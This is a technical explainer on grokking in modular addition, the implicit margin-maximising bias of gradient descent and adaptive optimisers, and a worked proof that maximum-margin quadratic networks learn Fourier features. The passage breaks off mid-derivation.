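# Margin maximisation, feature emergence and grokking in neural networks

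## Modular addition, delayed generalisation and the margin

For a fixed whole number p, modular addition takes two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1, adds them, and keeps only the remainder after division by p, written (a + b) mod p. Clocks do this with p = 12, where ten o'clock plus four hours is two o'clock. There are only p² possible pairs (a, b), so the whole task fits in one square table. Machine learning researchers study this task because small neural networks trained on part of the table behave oddly in two ways. They often get every training entry right long before they get the missing entries right. Once they get the missing entries right, their weights follow sine and cosine waves, although nobody built these waves into the data or the architecture. One line of theory attributes the waves, and perhaps the delay, to a single quantity called the margin.

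### Grokking

The delay got its name from Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network that also underlies large language models, on equations in which every number was an arbitrary symbol, so that the data gave no hint of the numbers' size or order. In their best-known run the operation was division modulo 97, and a random half of all the equations formed the training set. Training accuracy came close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 optimisation steps. Accuracy on the other half showed very little improvement until about 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to catch up. (Division is less of a departure from addition than it looks. For a network that receives only symbols, multiplication modulo a prime p is the same table as addition modulo p − 1 with the entries renamed, once zero is left out.)

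Grokking, or delayed generalisation, is a rise in test accuracy (accuracy on pairs outside the training set) long after training accuracy has reached 100%. Power and colleagues saw long delays when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise within the allotted steps. With more data, the two accuracy curves tended to rise together. On a related task, composing permutations of five objects, when they trained on about 25 to 30% of the data, removing a further 1% raised the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50%. Weight decay, which shrinks all parameters by a small fraction at every step, more than halved the amount of data needed compared with most other interventions. They left it out of the million-step run to show how late generalisation can begin.

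### The task and the network

Most of the later theory replaces the transformer with a simpler network. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical version. Each number becomes a one-hot vector, a list of p entries that are all zero except for a 1 at the number's position. The two vectors, joined end to end, form an input of length 2p. A hidden layer processes this input, and an output layer returns p scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. The prediction is the answer with the largest logit. For training, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is the average, over training pairs, of the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability.

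Lyu and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons on a random 40% of the 9,409 input pairs for addition modulo p = 97, using plain gradient descent and slight weight decay. Training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps, while test accuracy stayed near chance, about 1%. Test accuracy jumped to 100% after roughly ten times as many steps.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) produced the same pattern in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, with p = 23, three-quarters of the pairs used for training, and strong weight decay. Their network adds the two one-hot vectors before the first layer, so (3, 8) and (8, 3) give identical outputs. A network like this that memorises one pair also gets its mirror image right, even when the mirror image is in the test set. Most test pairs here have their mirror image in the training set, so memorisation alone can raise test accuracy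 well above 1/p, which makes 1/p the wrong baseline for "no generalisation".

The network most convenient for proofs replaces the usual activation function with a square. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, use it, and so do Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?* Each neuron carries three vectors of length p, called u, v and w. Because the inputs are one-hot, multiplying u by the vector for a simply looks up the entry u_a, and likewise v_b for b. The neuron adds the two entries, squares the sum and multiplies the vector w by the result:

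(u_a + v_b)² w

The c-th entry of this vector is the neuron's contribution to the logit of answer c. The network's output f(a, b) is the sum of these vectors over all neurons. In the formula, u₃ and u₄ are separate free parameters, so nothing connects the number 3 with the number 4. If the weights end up varying smoothly around the circle, that order comes from training.

Now multiply every parameter by a positive number s. Each neuron's output becomes

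(s·u_a + s·v_b)² (s·w) = s³ (u_a + v_b)² w

and so the whole output grows by a factor of s³. A network whose output grows by s to the power L under this operation is homogeneous of degree L; the quadratic network has degree 3. (The network of Lyu and colleagues has degree 2, because its activation function, the ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero and lets a positive factor pass straight through.) Scaling leaves the order of the logits alone, so it cannot change a single prediction. As Lyu and colleagues point out, any classifier that a homogeneous network can represent at one weight norm, it can represent at every other.

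### The margin

The margin of a network on one data point is the logit of the correct class minus the largest of the other logits. It is positive when the network is right and negative when it is wrong. The margin on a dataset is the smallest margin over all its points, so a single pair of inputs with a low margin can determine the value for the whole addition table.

Homogeneity makes this raw number a poor measure. Suppose p = 3 and the dataset is the single pair (1, 1), whose right answer is 2. The made-up logits below are for a quadratic network A, the same network with all its weights doubled, and a different network B.

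| Network | Norm of weights | Logits for 0, 1, 2 | Margin | Normalised margin | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.91 |
| A, weights doubled | 2 | 0.8, 2.4, 4.0 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| B | 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.85 |

Doubling the weights multiplies the logits, and therefore the margin, by 2³ = 8, but doesn't change how the network classifies. The normalised margin corrects for this scaling by taking the dataset margin after the parameters are rescaled to norm one. For a network of degree 3, this is the raw margin divided by the cube of the norm, so the doubled A has a normalised margin of 1.6 / 2³ = 0.2, the same as A. Only a change in the direction of the weights, meaning their proportions to one another, can raise the normalised margin, as in B. The doubled A has a far lower loss than B although its normalised margin is half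 as large, so a falling training loss does not by itself show that the normalised margin is growing.

A maximum-margin solution is a setting of the parameters, with norm at most one, that gives the largest possible dataset margin. Which setting that is depends on the norm. Replacing one neuron with two copies of itself, each scaled by the cube root of one half, leaves the function unchanged because each copy contributes half the original output. But it raises the Euclidean norm of that neuron's weights by about 12%, so the split carries a penalty under that norm. Morwani and colleagues instead use the L2,3 norm, the cube root of the sum over neurons of each neuron's cubed Euclidean norm, which the split does not change. This is one way to see why *Where Do Features Come From?* (Edelman, Morwani and colleagues, 2023), a plain-language companion to the theory, calls it the natural norm for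 quadratic activations. Ordinary weight decay, however, shrinks the Euclidean norm.

### Waves on the residues

The numbers 0 to p − 1 are the residues modulo p, and a weight vector such as u is a function on them. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites such a function as a mixture of waves. In the form that Morwani and colleagues use, the coefficient at frequency j is

û(j) = Σ u_a exp(−2πi·ja/p), summed over a = 0, …, p − 1

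Any real vector of odd length p can be written exactly as a constant plus (p − 1)/2 cosines, each with its own amplitude and phase. The number is (p − 1)/2 because the frequencies k and p − k give the same cosine on whole numbers. Every weight vector, even a random one, is therefore a mixture of waves. A Fourier feature is a weight vector made up of a single wave, so u_a is proportional to cos(2πka/p + φ) for one frequency k and one phase φ.

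Such waves suit modular addition because of the expression cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns. If p is prime and k is not a multiple of p, that happens exactly when a + b − c is divisible by p, which is to say when c is the right answer. For p = 5, a = 3 and b = 4, the sum is 7 and the right answer is 2:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
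|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| k = 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Either frequency alone gives the correct answer, 2, the highest value. The closest wrong answers are 1 and 3 at k = 1, and 0 and 4 at k = 2. Adding the rows gives all the wrong answers the same low value. This is a modest gain with five residues, but at p = 97 a single frequency leaves a gap of only about 0.002 between the right answer and the nearest wrong one, while the average over all 48 frequencies leaves a gap of about 1.01. This suggests why a network that must keep its smallest gap large at a limited norm might use many frequencies.

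The square in each neuron combines a and b. If u_a and v_b are cosines of the same frequency, then (u_a + v_b)² contains the product 2u_a v_b, which equals cos(2πk(a + b)/p) + cos(2πk(a − b)/p) by the product-to-sum formula. Multiplying the first term by a cosine in c gives half of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), the expression in the table, plus other terms. The other terms depend on the phases of the waves and largely cancel over many neurons with different phases. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives a full set of weights that works this way, and trained transformers turned out to use similar waves.

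### The kernel regime and the rich regime

The last pair of terms concerns how training moves the weights. Over a short enough distance any smooth function is close to a straight line. If the parameters θ stay near their random starting values θ₀, the network's output on an input x is therefore roughly

f(θ, x) ≈ f(θ₀, x) + ∇f(θ₀, x) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(θ₀, x) gives the sensitivity of the output to each parameter at the start of training. It acts as a fixed set of features, and training only adjusts how much of each is used. This is called the kernel regime because statisticians call learning with fixed features a kernel method. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) named it lazy training in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* and traced it to scale. In the rich regime, the features change substantially. In the quadratic network, a neuron that starts with random u and v still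 has essentially random u and v at the end of the kernel regime, even if the training loss is near zero by then, so Fourier features have to form outside that regime.

The effect of the starting weights' scale is easiest to work out for a homogeneous network. If the starting weights of a degree-3 network are multiplied by 10, the output becomes 10² = 100 times as sensitive to a small step in the weights, so fitting the same labels takes a step one hundredth as long. Because the weights are also ten times larger, the step relative to them is one thousandth of what it was. The network can therefore fit its data while the direction of its weights barely changes. This argument needs a starting output close to zero, which Lyu and colleagues arrange, in their experiments with larger starting weights, by setting the second layer to zero. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*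 (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) also lists very wide layers, multiplying the outputs by a large constant, and shrinking the labels as ways to produce this effect.

The two regimes can lead to different solutions on the same data. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) shows this exactly for a simple model that is linear in its inputs but uses squared parameters, when many solutions fit the training set perfectly. If the initial parameters are very large, gradient descent with tiny steps reaches the solution whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. If they are very small, it reaches the solution whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to have few non-zero coefficients. When only a few inputs matter, the second solution generalises from far fewer examples. Such a preference, which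 comes from the training method rather than the loss, is called an implicit bias.

### Two questions

Why training produces these features and why generalisation comes so late are separate questions. They are easy to confuse because, in the usual experiment, the waves sharpen around the time that test accuracy rises, but the features and the delay can each occur without the other. Edelman and colleagues, who explicitly set the second question aside, trained on the full table, which leaves no unseen pairs and so no delay to explain, and the waves still appeared. Kumar and colleagues found delayed generalisation when fitting a polynomial to random continuous inputs, a task without residues.

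The usefulness of waves does not settle the first question either. Morwani and colleagues construct weights for the quadratic network that fit every entry of the table without being concentrated on a few frequencies, so the architecture does not force this concentration. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) likewise notes that gradient descent need not find Fourier features just because they can represent modular addition. Something has to favour them over the alternatives, and one candidate is that they give the largest margin. The second question requires more from a theory, because a theorem about the solution that training approaches in the limit could fully explain the waves without predicting whether they appear after a thousand steps or a million.

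## Why gradient training tends to enlarge the margin

Cross-entropy loss has no explicit margin term, but lowering it tends to enlarge the margin because the loss on a correctly classified example keeps falling as its margin grows. When the margin q is large, the loss on that example is of the order of e^(−q), which is small but never zero. Gradient descent therefore keeps changing the weights after training accuracy has reached 100%, and the examples with the smallest margins have the most influence on those changes. An example with a margin of 5 has about 150 times as much influence as one with a margin of 10.

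### Linear classifiers

The effect is easiest to prove for a linear classifier with two classes. It predicts the label of an input x, +1 or −1, from the sign of w·x, where w is its weight vector. Its margin on an example with label y is y(w·x), and its loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x))), the two-class form of cross-entropy. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) assumed that the data are separable, meaning that some weight vector classifies every example correctly, and that gradient descent uses a fixed, sufficiently small step size.

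Under these assumptions the weights never settle. Moving along a separating vector always lowers the loss, so the gradient cannot be zero at any finite w. Yet gradient descent with small steps on a smooth loss does drive the gradient towards zero, and here that can happen only if the norm of w grows without limit. The loss then tends to zero, and what remains to be found is the direction in which w grows. Soudry and colleagues proved that after t steps

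w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest vector that has a margin of at least 1 on every example. Rescaling turns this into the problem of finding the largest margin at norm one, so ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset and otherwise grows no faster than log log t. The direction of w therefore converges to that of ŵ from any starting point, although neither the norm nor the margin is part of the objective.

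Because the weighting is exponential, the gradient becomes a positive combination of the examples with the smallest margin (the support vectors) as the norm grows. The starting value of w becomes negligible as w grows, so its limiting direction is also a positive combination of support vectors. In a linear model, only the maximum-margin direction has this property.

The logarithm comes from the same weighting. Take one weight w, one example and the loss e^(−w). With infinitesimal steps, w grows at rate e^(−w), so at time t, w = log(t + C), where the constant C depends on the starting weight. The loss is then 1/(t + C). Each unit increase in w takes e ≈ 2.7 times as long as the previous one. In general, Soudry and colleagues found that the loss falls like 1/t, while the gap between the current normalised margin and the maximum shrinks only like 1/log t.

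The result also holds for cross-entropy with many classes, for almost every separable dataset. The constraint is then that the correct class's score exceeds every other class's score by at least 1, which matches the definition of the margin for modular addition.

These theorems depend on the loss function. They do not apply to a squared loss on the outputs, which can reach its minimum at finite weights, so the norm need not diverge. They also do not cover losses with heavier, polynomial tails, for which follow-up work found that gradient descent does not converge to the maximum-margin direction.

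Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, in 2017. Between epochs 400 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), training error fell from 0.07% to zero and the norm rose from 20.3 to 27.5. Validation error, measured on held-out images, fell only from 9.1% to 8.9%. Validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18, because a growing norm also increases the loss on examples the network still misclassifies. The experiment fits the theory, but slow growth of the margin, as seen here, does not by itself produce the sudden improvement in validation accuracy seen in grokking.

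### Homogeneous networks without weight decay

The support-vector argument does not cover neural networks, because they are not linear in their weights. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) gives a replacement for networks that are homogeneous of any degree L. Its main results cover gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, and apply to ReLU networks. For finite steps, the results require the output to be twice differentiable in the weights, which is true of the quadratic network but not of ReLU networks.

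The other main assumption is that the training loss falls below a threshold at some point. For the loss Σ e^(−q_n), where q_n is the margin on example n, the threshold is 1. Every term in this sum is positive, so when the sum is below 1, each term is also below 1. Every q_n is then positive, and training accuracy is 100%. The theorem describes only training after this point.

Lyu and Li then track a smoothed version of the normalised margin:

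γ̃ = log(1/loss) / ‖θ‖^L

With N training examples, γ̃ lies below the true normalised margin by at most log N / ‖θ‖^L. The norm grows without limit, so this difference shrinks to zero. Lyu and Li proved that γ̃ never decreases, and that it strictly increases whenever the direction of the weights changes. The true normalised margin may fall briefly, but it trends upwards.

The proof splits the motion of the weights into an outward part, which changes their norm, and a sideways part, which changes their direction:

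1. Homogeneity fixes the outward part. Since q_n grows like the L-th power of the scale, half the squared norm grows at the rate L Σ e^(−q_n) q_n, which is at least L × loss × log(1/loss).
2. Under gradient flow the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of the weights. By Pythagoras' theorem, this is the squared outward speed plus the squared sideways speed.
3. Outward motion alone would raise log(1/loss) at least as fast, proportionally, as ‖θ‖^L, so γ̃ would not fall. Sideways motion lowers the loss further without adding to the norm, so it raises γ̃.

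The normalised margin has an upper limit, which restricts how much the weights can change direction as their norm grows. At some moments, therefore, the direction must barely change relative to that growth. Lyu and Li showed that the weights at these moments, when rescaled, are close to Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) points, and that every limit of the direction is the direction of an exact KKT point. At such a point, to first order, no small change to the weights can reduce their norm while keeping every margin at or above 1.

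For the loss and the norm they also obtained exact rates, up to constant factors. The norm grows like (log T)^(1/L) and the loss falls like 1/(T (log T)^(2−2/L)), where T is the training time, or for finite steps the sum of the learning rates. Without the constants, the formulas give:

| Training time T | 10³ | 10⁶ | 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier: norm | 6.9 | 13.8 | 27.6 |
| Linear classifier: gap to the maximum margin | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
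| Linear classifier: loss | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹² |
| Degree-3 network: norm | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Degree-3 network: loss | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Halving the gap for the linear classifier means squaring the training time. A run of a thousand steps would have to continue to a million, and a run of a million to a trillion. For the degree-3 network, squaring the training time raises the norm by only about 26%. (The rates for networks concern the loss and the norm, and do not determine how quickly the normalised margin approaches its limit.)

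Lyu and Li saw this slowness in 2019 when they trained convolutional networks on the MNIST handwritten digits. At a constant learning rate, the normalised margin kept rising but reached only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When they increased the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 in the same number of epochs. By then the loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, far smaller than standard computer arithmetic can represent. Ordinary long runs without weight decay can fail numerically well before the loss gets that small.

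### A KKT point need not be the maximum

For a linear classifier, a KKT point is automatically the maximum-margin solution. For a network it need not be, and Lyu and Li point out that counterexamples are easy to construct. Here is one with two weights, u and v, and a single training example on which the margin is

q = u³ + 2v³

This model is homogeneous of degree 3. At norm one, u = 1, v = 0 gives a margin of 1, and u = 0, v = 1 gives the maximum, 2. Both are KKT points and local maxima. Under gradient flow, u grows at a rate proportional to 3u² and v at a rate proportional to 6v², so the larger weight tends to grow faster. If both start positive and u starts more than twice as large as v, u grows without limit while v stays finite. The normalised margin then tends to 1, half the maximum, even though every assumption of the theorem holds.

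Another result of Lyu and Li explains the failure. For smooth two-class networks, they proved that the limiting weights are the maximum-margin linear classifier on a fixed set of features, as in the kernel regime. These features are the gradients of the network's output at the limiting direction. In the example, the gradient with respect to v is 6v², which is zero when v = 0, so the linear classifier puts no weight on that feature. A KKT point is thus optimal for the network's final features, but other features might allow a larger margin. Whether they do is the question that matters if the margin is to explain why networks learn waves.

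### Weight decay and global minimisers

With weight decay the norm stops growing, so Lyu and Li's theorem no longer applies. An older paper, *Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018), covers this case by studying the global minimiser of the average logistic loss plus a penalty λ‖θ‖^r, for any norm and any positive power r. The global minimiser is the setting of the weights with the lowest penalised loss. The paper assumes a homogeneous network that can separate the training data. As λ goes to zero, the normalised margin of the minimiser tends to γ*, the largest normalised margin the network can achieve. The result extends to cross-entropy with many classes.

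A comparison of two networks of equal norm shows why:

1. As λ shrinks, the norm of the minimiser must grow without limit. With a bounded norm the loss on the data would stay above some positive number. Scaling up a maximum-margin network slowly enough makes both the loss and the penalty tend to zero, so it would eventually do better.
2. Suppose that the minimiser has norm s and a normalised margin of only γ* − ε. Its worst example alone then contributes at least about exp(−s^L(γ* − ε))/(2n) to the average loss over n examples.
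3. A maximum-margin network scaled to the same norm s pays the same penalty, but its loss is at most exp(−s^L γ*). This is smaller by a factor of at least exp(s^L ε)/(2n), which exceeds 1 once s is large. The supposed minimiser was not a minimiser after all, so ε must shrink to zero.

The argument requires a large norm, and therefore a weak penalty. With the roughly 3,760 training pairs that Lyu, Jin and colleagues used for modular addition, it rules out a shortfall of ε = 0.1 only when s^L exceeds about 90. At a fixed positive λ, the minimiser is generally not a maximum-margin solution, as Soudry and colleagues note for linear models. But the theorem allows a choice of norm, so it covers the L2,3 norm, whereas Lyu and Li's result for gradient descent concerns the Euclidean norm.

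The theorem is about the global minimum and does not guarantee that training reaches it. In the two-weight example with weight decay, the push on v from the data is proportional to v², while the shrinkage from weight decay is proportional to v. Near v = 0 the shrinkage is stronger, so a small v decays to zero. Training then settles at a local minimum that uses only u, although the global minimum uses only v. The theorem also does not establish how long any stage of training takes, so the claim that weight decay produces a sudden late switch from the kernel regime to the rich regime needs a separate analysis of the training path.

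Wei and colleagues proved that, for two-layer networks of infinite width, a noisy form of gradient descent gets close to the global minimum in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the relevant quantities, including 1/λ. The noise amounts to restarting a tiny fraction of the neurons at random at every step, so that some neuron always lies in a useful direction. The proof doesn't cover the quadratic network, because it requires neurons that are homogeneous of degree 2 and the quadratic network's neurons have degree 3.

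A small simulation from 2018 compared two training runs of a two-layer network with large starting weights on 200 artificial examples, one with a penalty and one without. The training error reached zero within the first 50 of 20,000 steps. The penalised network ended with a larger margin and better test accuracy, and it moved further from its starting point, while the unpenalised one stayed in the kernel regime. This shows that a penalty can improve both the margin and generalisation after the network has fitted the data, but not that the larger margin caused the better generalisation.

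### The optimiser selects the norm

The Euclidean norm in Lyu and Li's theorem comes from gradient descent. Gradient descent belongs to a family of methods called steepest descent. Each takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among steps of a given length, but they measure length differently. If length is Euclidean, the best step follows the negative gradient. If length means the largest change to any single weight, the best step changes every weight by the same amount and uses only the signs of the gradient's entries.

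Suppose a linear classifier has one training example, x = (2, 1), with label +1. Starting from zero, gradient descent adds multiples of (2, 1) to the weights, and the sign method adds multiples of (1, 1). The direction (2, 1) gives the largest margin among weight vectors with the same Euclidean norm, and (1, 1) gives the largest margin among those with the same largest absolute weight. Each method therefore finds the maximum-margin direction for the norm that limits its steps.

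*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) attributes the general pattern to Gunasekar and colleagues, who proved it for linear models in 2018, and to Tsilivis and colleagues, who extended it to homogeneous networks in 2025. For networks, the guarantee is a KKT point for the norm in question, as with gradient descent. Gronich and Vardi's own result concerns Adam, a popular optimiser for large models. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and it moves the weight by the first average divided by the square root of the second. When gradients change slowly, this ratio is close to +1 or −1, so Adam resembles the sign method. Gronich and Vardi proved that in that case Adam's limiting direction is a KKT point for the largest absolute weight.

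The theorem covers two-class problems and networks that are smooth in their weights. The learning rate must shrink faster than t^(1/L−1), which for a degree-3 network is t^(−2/3), but its sum must be infinite. The theorem also assumes, without proof, that the direction converges to one with a positive margin. It leaves out Adam's stability constant, a small number that the usual implementation adds to the denominator to avoid division by zero. In experiments on 2,048 MNIST digits, with a learning rate that met these conditions, gradient descent achieved the largest margin under the Euclidean norm, while Adam and the sign method with momentum did best under the norm that takes the largest absolute weight.

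Most training runs do not reduce the learning rate so fast. *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) considers learning rates that vary as t^α and shows that Adam behaves differently once α exceeds 1/L − 1/2, where L is the network's degree. For a degree-3 network the boundary is −1/6, so a constant learning rate (α = 0) lies above it. In that regime the traces of large early gradients never disappear from Adam's denominator, because later gradients shrink at least as fast as those traces fade. The denominators of the different weights therefore approach fixed proportions that depend on the run. Adam ends up at a KKT point for a weighted Euclidean margin, and the weighting depends partly on the starting point. For deep linear networks, the paper proves that no squared norm can describe the outcome of every run.

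A degree-2 network with a constant learning rate is exactly on the boundary. The relevant norm is still the largest absolute weight in this case, provided that the gradient direction converges to a limit with no zero entries. The two-layer ReLU network and the quadratic network can therefore have different margin biases under the same optimiser settings, at least in two-class problems.

Adam also changes how fast the loss falls. *Watch Your Step* shows that when α is above 1/L − 1, Adam without the stability constant reduces the loss exponentially in time. The rate depends mainly on β₂, which controls how long past squared gradients affect Adam's updates. At the common value of 0.999, the loss eventually falls by a factor of ten about every 4,600 steps. Under gradient descent with a constant learning rate, each further tenfold reduction multiplies the total training time by slightly less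 than ten. An argument that attributes a long delay to logarithmic growth of the norm under gradient descent therefore may not apply to Adam.

In practice Adam's stability constant is not zero, and it dominates the denominator of the update once the gradients are small enough. Adam then takes steps proportional to its running average of the gradient, as gradient descent with momentum does. Gronich and Vardi compared runs on MNIST with the constant at zero and at the default 10⁻⁸, and found similar margins for most of training. Late in the runs with the default constant, under the faster-shrinking learning rates, the Euclidean margin rose and the margin normalised by the largest absolute weight fell. The norm in a theorem about the limit may therefore differ from the one that mattered during the observed part of training.

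Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, shows the same sensitivity. In its ideal form it replaces the gradient matrix with one whose non-zero singular values all equal 1. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its principal directions, and the largest is the spectral norm. In their paper on Adam and Muon, Gronich and Vardi showed that ideal Muon leads to KKT points of the margin problem when the weights are measured by the largest spectral norm of any layer, under much the same conditions as for Adam. Practical Muon approximates the replacement with five rounds of a polynomial and includes a stability constant. In *From Spectral to Frobenius*, Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) proved that on separable linear data these two changes make Muon maximise the same margin as gradient descent, because its update becomes proportional to the gradient when gradients are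 tiny. Removing only the constant does not restore the spectral margin, and with a fixed number of rounds the weights may end up in a direction that maximises neither margin.

For AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay, both papers by Gronich and Vardi cite a 2024 result by Xie and Li. Under smoothness assumptions, if AdamW converges, it converges to a KKT point of the problem of minimising the loss subject to a bound on the largest absolute weight. The Fourier transform preserves Euclidean length, up to a constant factor, but not the largest absolute entry. A proof that Fourier features (waves) maximise a margin under a norm built from Euclidean lengths therefore does not show that they maximise it under the norm that AdamW bounds.

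## The view that the largest margin determines the features: modular addition

For the quadratic network, the maximum-margin solution to modular addition can be worked out exactly, and it consists entirely of waves. Morwani and colleagues did this in 2023 and drew a strong conclusion from it. In their words, "margin maximization alone can be used to fully specify the features learned" by a network. Their theorem measures the weights by the L2,3 norm and takes all p² pairs as the dataset, for a prime p greater than 2. If the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, the largest margin it can have at norm one is

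γ* = √(2/27) / (√p (p − 1))

Every network with this margin has these properties:

- Each neuron uses one frequency k, with the same amplitude λ in all three of its vectors: u_a = λ cos(2πka/p + θ_u), v_b = λ cos(2πkb/p + θ_v) and w_c = λ cos(2πkc/p + θ_w).
- The phases of each neuron satisfy θ_u + θ_v = θ_w.
- Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron.

The theorem shows that every network with the largest margin is wave-based. Finding one such network would not have been enough, since a quite different network might have had the same margin.

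### An upper bound from averages

The dataset margin is hard to maximise directly. It is the minimum, over p² input pairs, of the correct logit minus the largest of the p − 1 wrong logits, and both the minimum and the maximum depend on all the neurons at once. The proof replaces both with averages, which give an upper bound on the margin. The next step is to find a network that reaches this bound.

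The minimum of a list is also the smallest weighted average of the list, because all the weight can go on the smallest entry. The maximum margin is therefore

γ* = max over networks θ of (min over weightings q of the average margin of θ under q)

Swapping the maximum and the minimum can raise this value but never lower it. So for any fixed weighting q, the largest average margin that a network of norm one can achieve under q is an upper bound on γ*.

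The bound need not be tight. Suppose only two networks are available, with margins (3, 1) and (1, 3) on two pairs. The best dataset margin is 1, but both networks average 2 under equal weights, which gives a bound of 2. If a third network with margins (2, 2) is added, its dataset margin equals the bound, so it is optimal.

Morwani and colleagues look for a network θ* and a weighting q* of the input pairs that meet two conditions. Edelman and colleagues call these a certificate pair. First, no network of norm one may have a larger average margin under q* than θ*. Second, q* may put weight only on input pairs where θ* has its smallest margin, so that the average equals the minimum. For modular addition, Morwani and colleagues choose equal weights because adding 1 to every a and to every answer leaves the addition table unchanged. θ* must then have the same margin on all p² input pairs.

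The largest wrong logit needs similar treatment. The proof replaces it with the mean of the wrong logits, which is never larger, so the gap to the correct logit can only grow. (The general method also allows unequal weights on the wrong answers, and with only two classes it doesn't need this step.) Call the correct logit minus the mean wrong logit, averaged over all pairs, the average gap. For any network,

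dataset margin ≤ average margin ≤ average gap

All three are equal when every pair has the same margin and, on each pair, all the wrong answers tie.

### From the network to single neurons

Each logit is a sum of contributions from the neurons, and the average gap only averages and subtracts logits. It is therefore a sum of separate contributions, one per neuron. Let β be the largest contribution that a neuron of Euclidean norm one can make. Since the network has degree 3, a neuron of norm r contributes at most r³β, and a network whose neurons have norms r₁, …, r_m has an average gap of at most

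β (r₁³ + … + r_m³)

The sum in brackets is the cube of the L2,3 norm, so at norm one the average gap cannot exceed β. The gap equals β only if every non-zero neuron is a scaled copy of an optimal neuron. The problem therefore reduces from optimising a whole network to optimising the 3p weights of one neuron.

Under the L2,3 norm, a network can divide its weight among optimal neurons in any proportions and keep an average gap of β, provided that the neurons' cubed norms add up to 1. The construction below depends on this property of the norm because it combines many neurons to equalise the margins.

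Under the Euclidean norm, splitting a neuron carries a penalty. The bound β still holds, but only a network with a single active neuron can have an average gap of β, and such a network doesn't have equal margins across the table. Morwani and colleagues say they match the exponent in the norm to the degree of the network so that neurons can be combined freely.

### Why the squared terms cancel

The contribution of one neuron to the logit of answer c expands to

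(u_a + v_b)² w_c = u_a² w_c + v_b² w_c + 2 u_a v_b w_c

Let c = a + b − d (mod p), so that c is the right answer when d = 0 and a wrong one otherwise. For fixed a and d, as b runs through all the residues, c does too. The average of u_a² w_c over all pairs is therefore the mean of u² times the mean of w, whatever d is, so it cancels when the average for a wrong answer is subtracted from the average for the right one. The term v_b² w_c cancels in the same way. The squared terms can still change the gap a lot on an individual pair, but they cannot raise the average gap.

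That leaves 2 u_a v_b w_c. The inverse Fourier transform writes each vector as a sum of complex waves, for example

u_a = (1/p) Σ û(j) exp(2πi·ja/p), summed over j = 0, …, p − 1

Multiply a wave of frequency j in a, one of frequency k in b, and one of frequency l in a + b − d. The product has frequency j + l in a and k + l in b. Over a full set of residues a wave averages to zero unless its frequency is zero modulo p, so a product survives only if j = k = −l. The j = 0 product is the same for every d, so it also drops out of the gap. The average gap of the neuron is then

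(2 / ((p − 1)p²)) · Σ û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j), summed over j ≠ 0

A frequency therefore contributes only if it appears in all three vectors. For example, a neuron with frequency 3 in u and frequency 5 in v has an average gap of zero, however large its weights are.

Because the weights are real numbers, the terms for j and −j are complex conjugates, and together they add

(4 / ((p − 1)p²)) · |û(j)| |v̂(j)| |ŵ(j)| · cos(θ_u + θ_v − θ_w)

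where the phases are those at frequency j. Changing a phase costs nothing, because the norm depends only on the magnitudes. The best choice makes the last cosine equal to 1, which gives the condition θ_u + θ_v = θ_w.

### Why each neuron uses one frequency

Parseval's theorem turns the limit on the neuron's norm into a limit on its Fourier coefficients. The sum of |û(j)|² over all p frequencies, called the energy of u, equals p times the sum of u_a². For a neuron of norm one, the energies of u, v and w therefore add up to p. (The proof outline in the paper's main text has 1 in place of p. The full proof in the appendix has p, and only p gives the theorem's constant.)

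Energy at frequency zero is wasted, since it adds nothing to the gap. The remaining frequencies come in pairs j and −j with equal energy, so the frequencies from 1 to (p − 1)/2 share a total of p/2. Let z_j be the energy at frequency j, summed over the three vectors. For a given z_j, the product of the three magnitudes is largest when they are equal, and it is then (z_j/3)^(3/2). What remains is to choose the z_j, with a sum of p/2, so as to maximise

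Σ z_j^(3/2)

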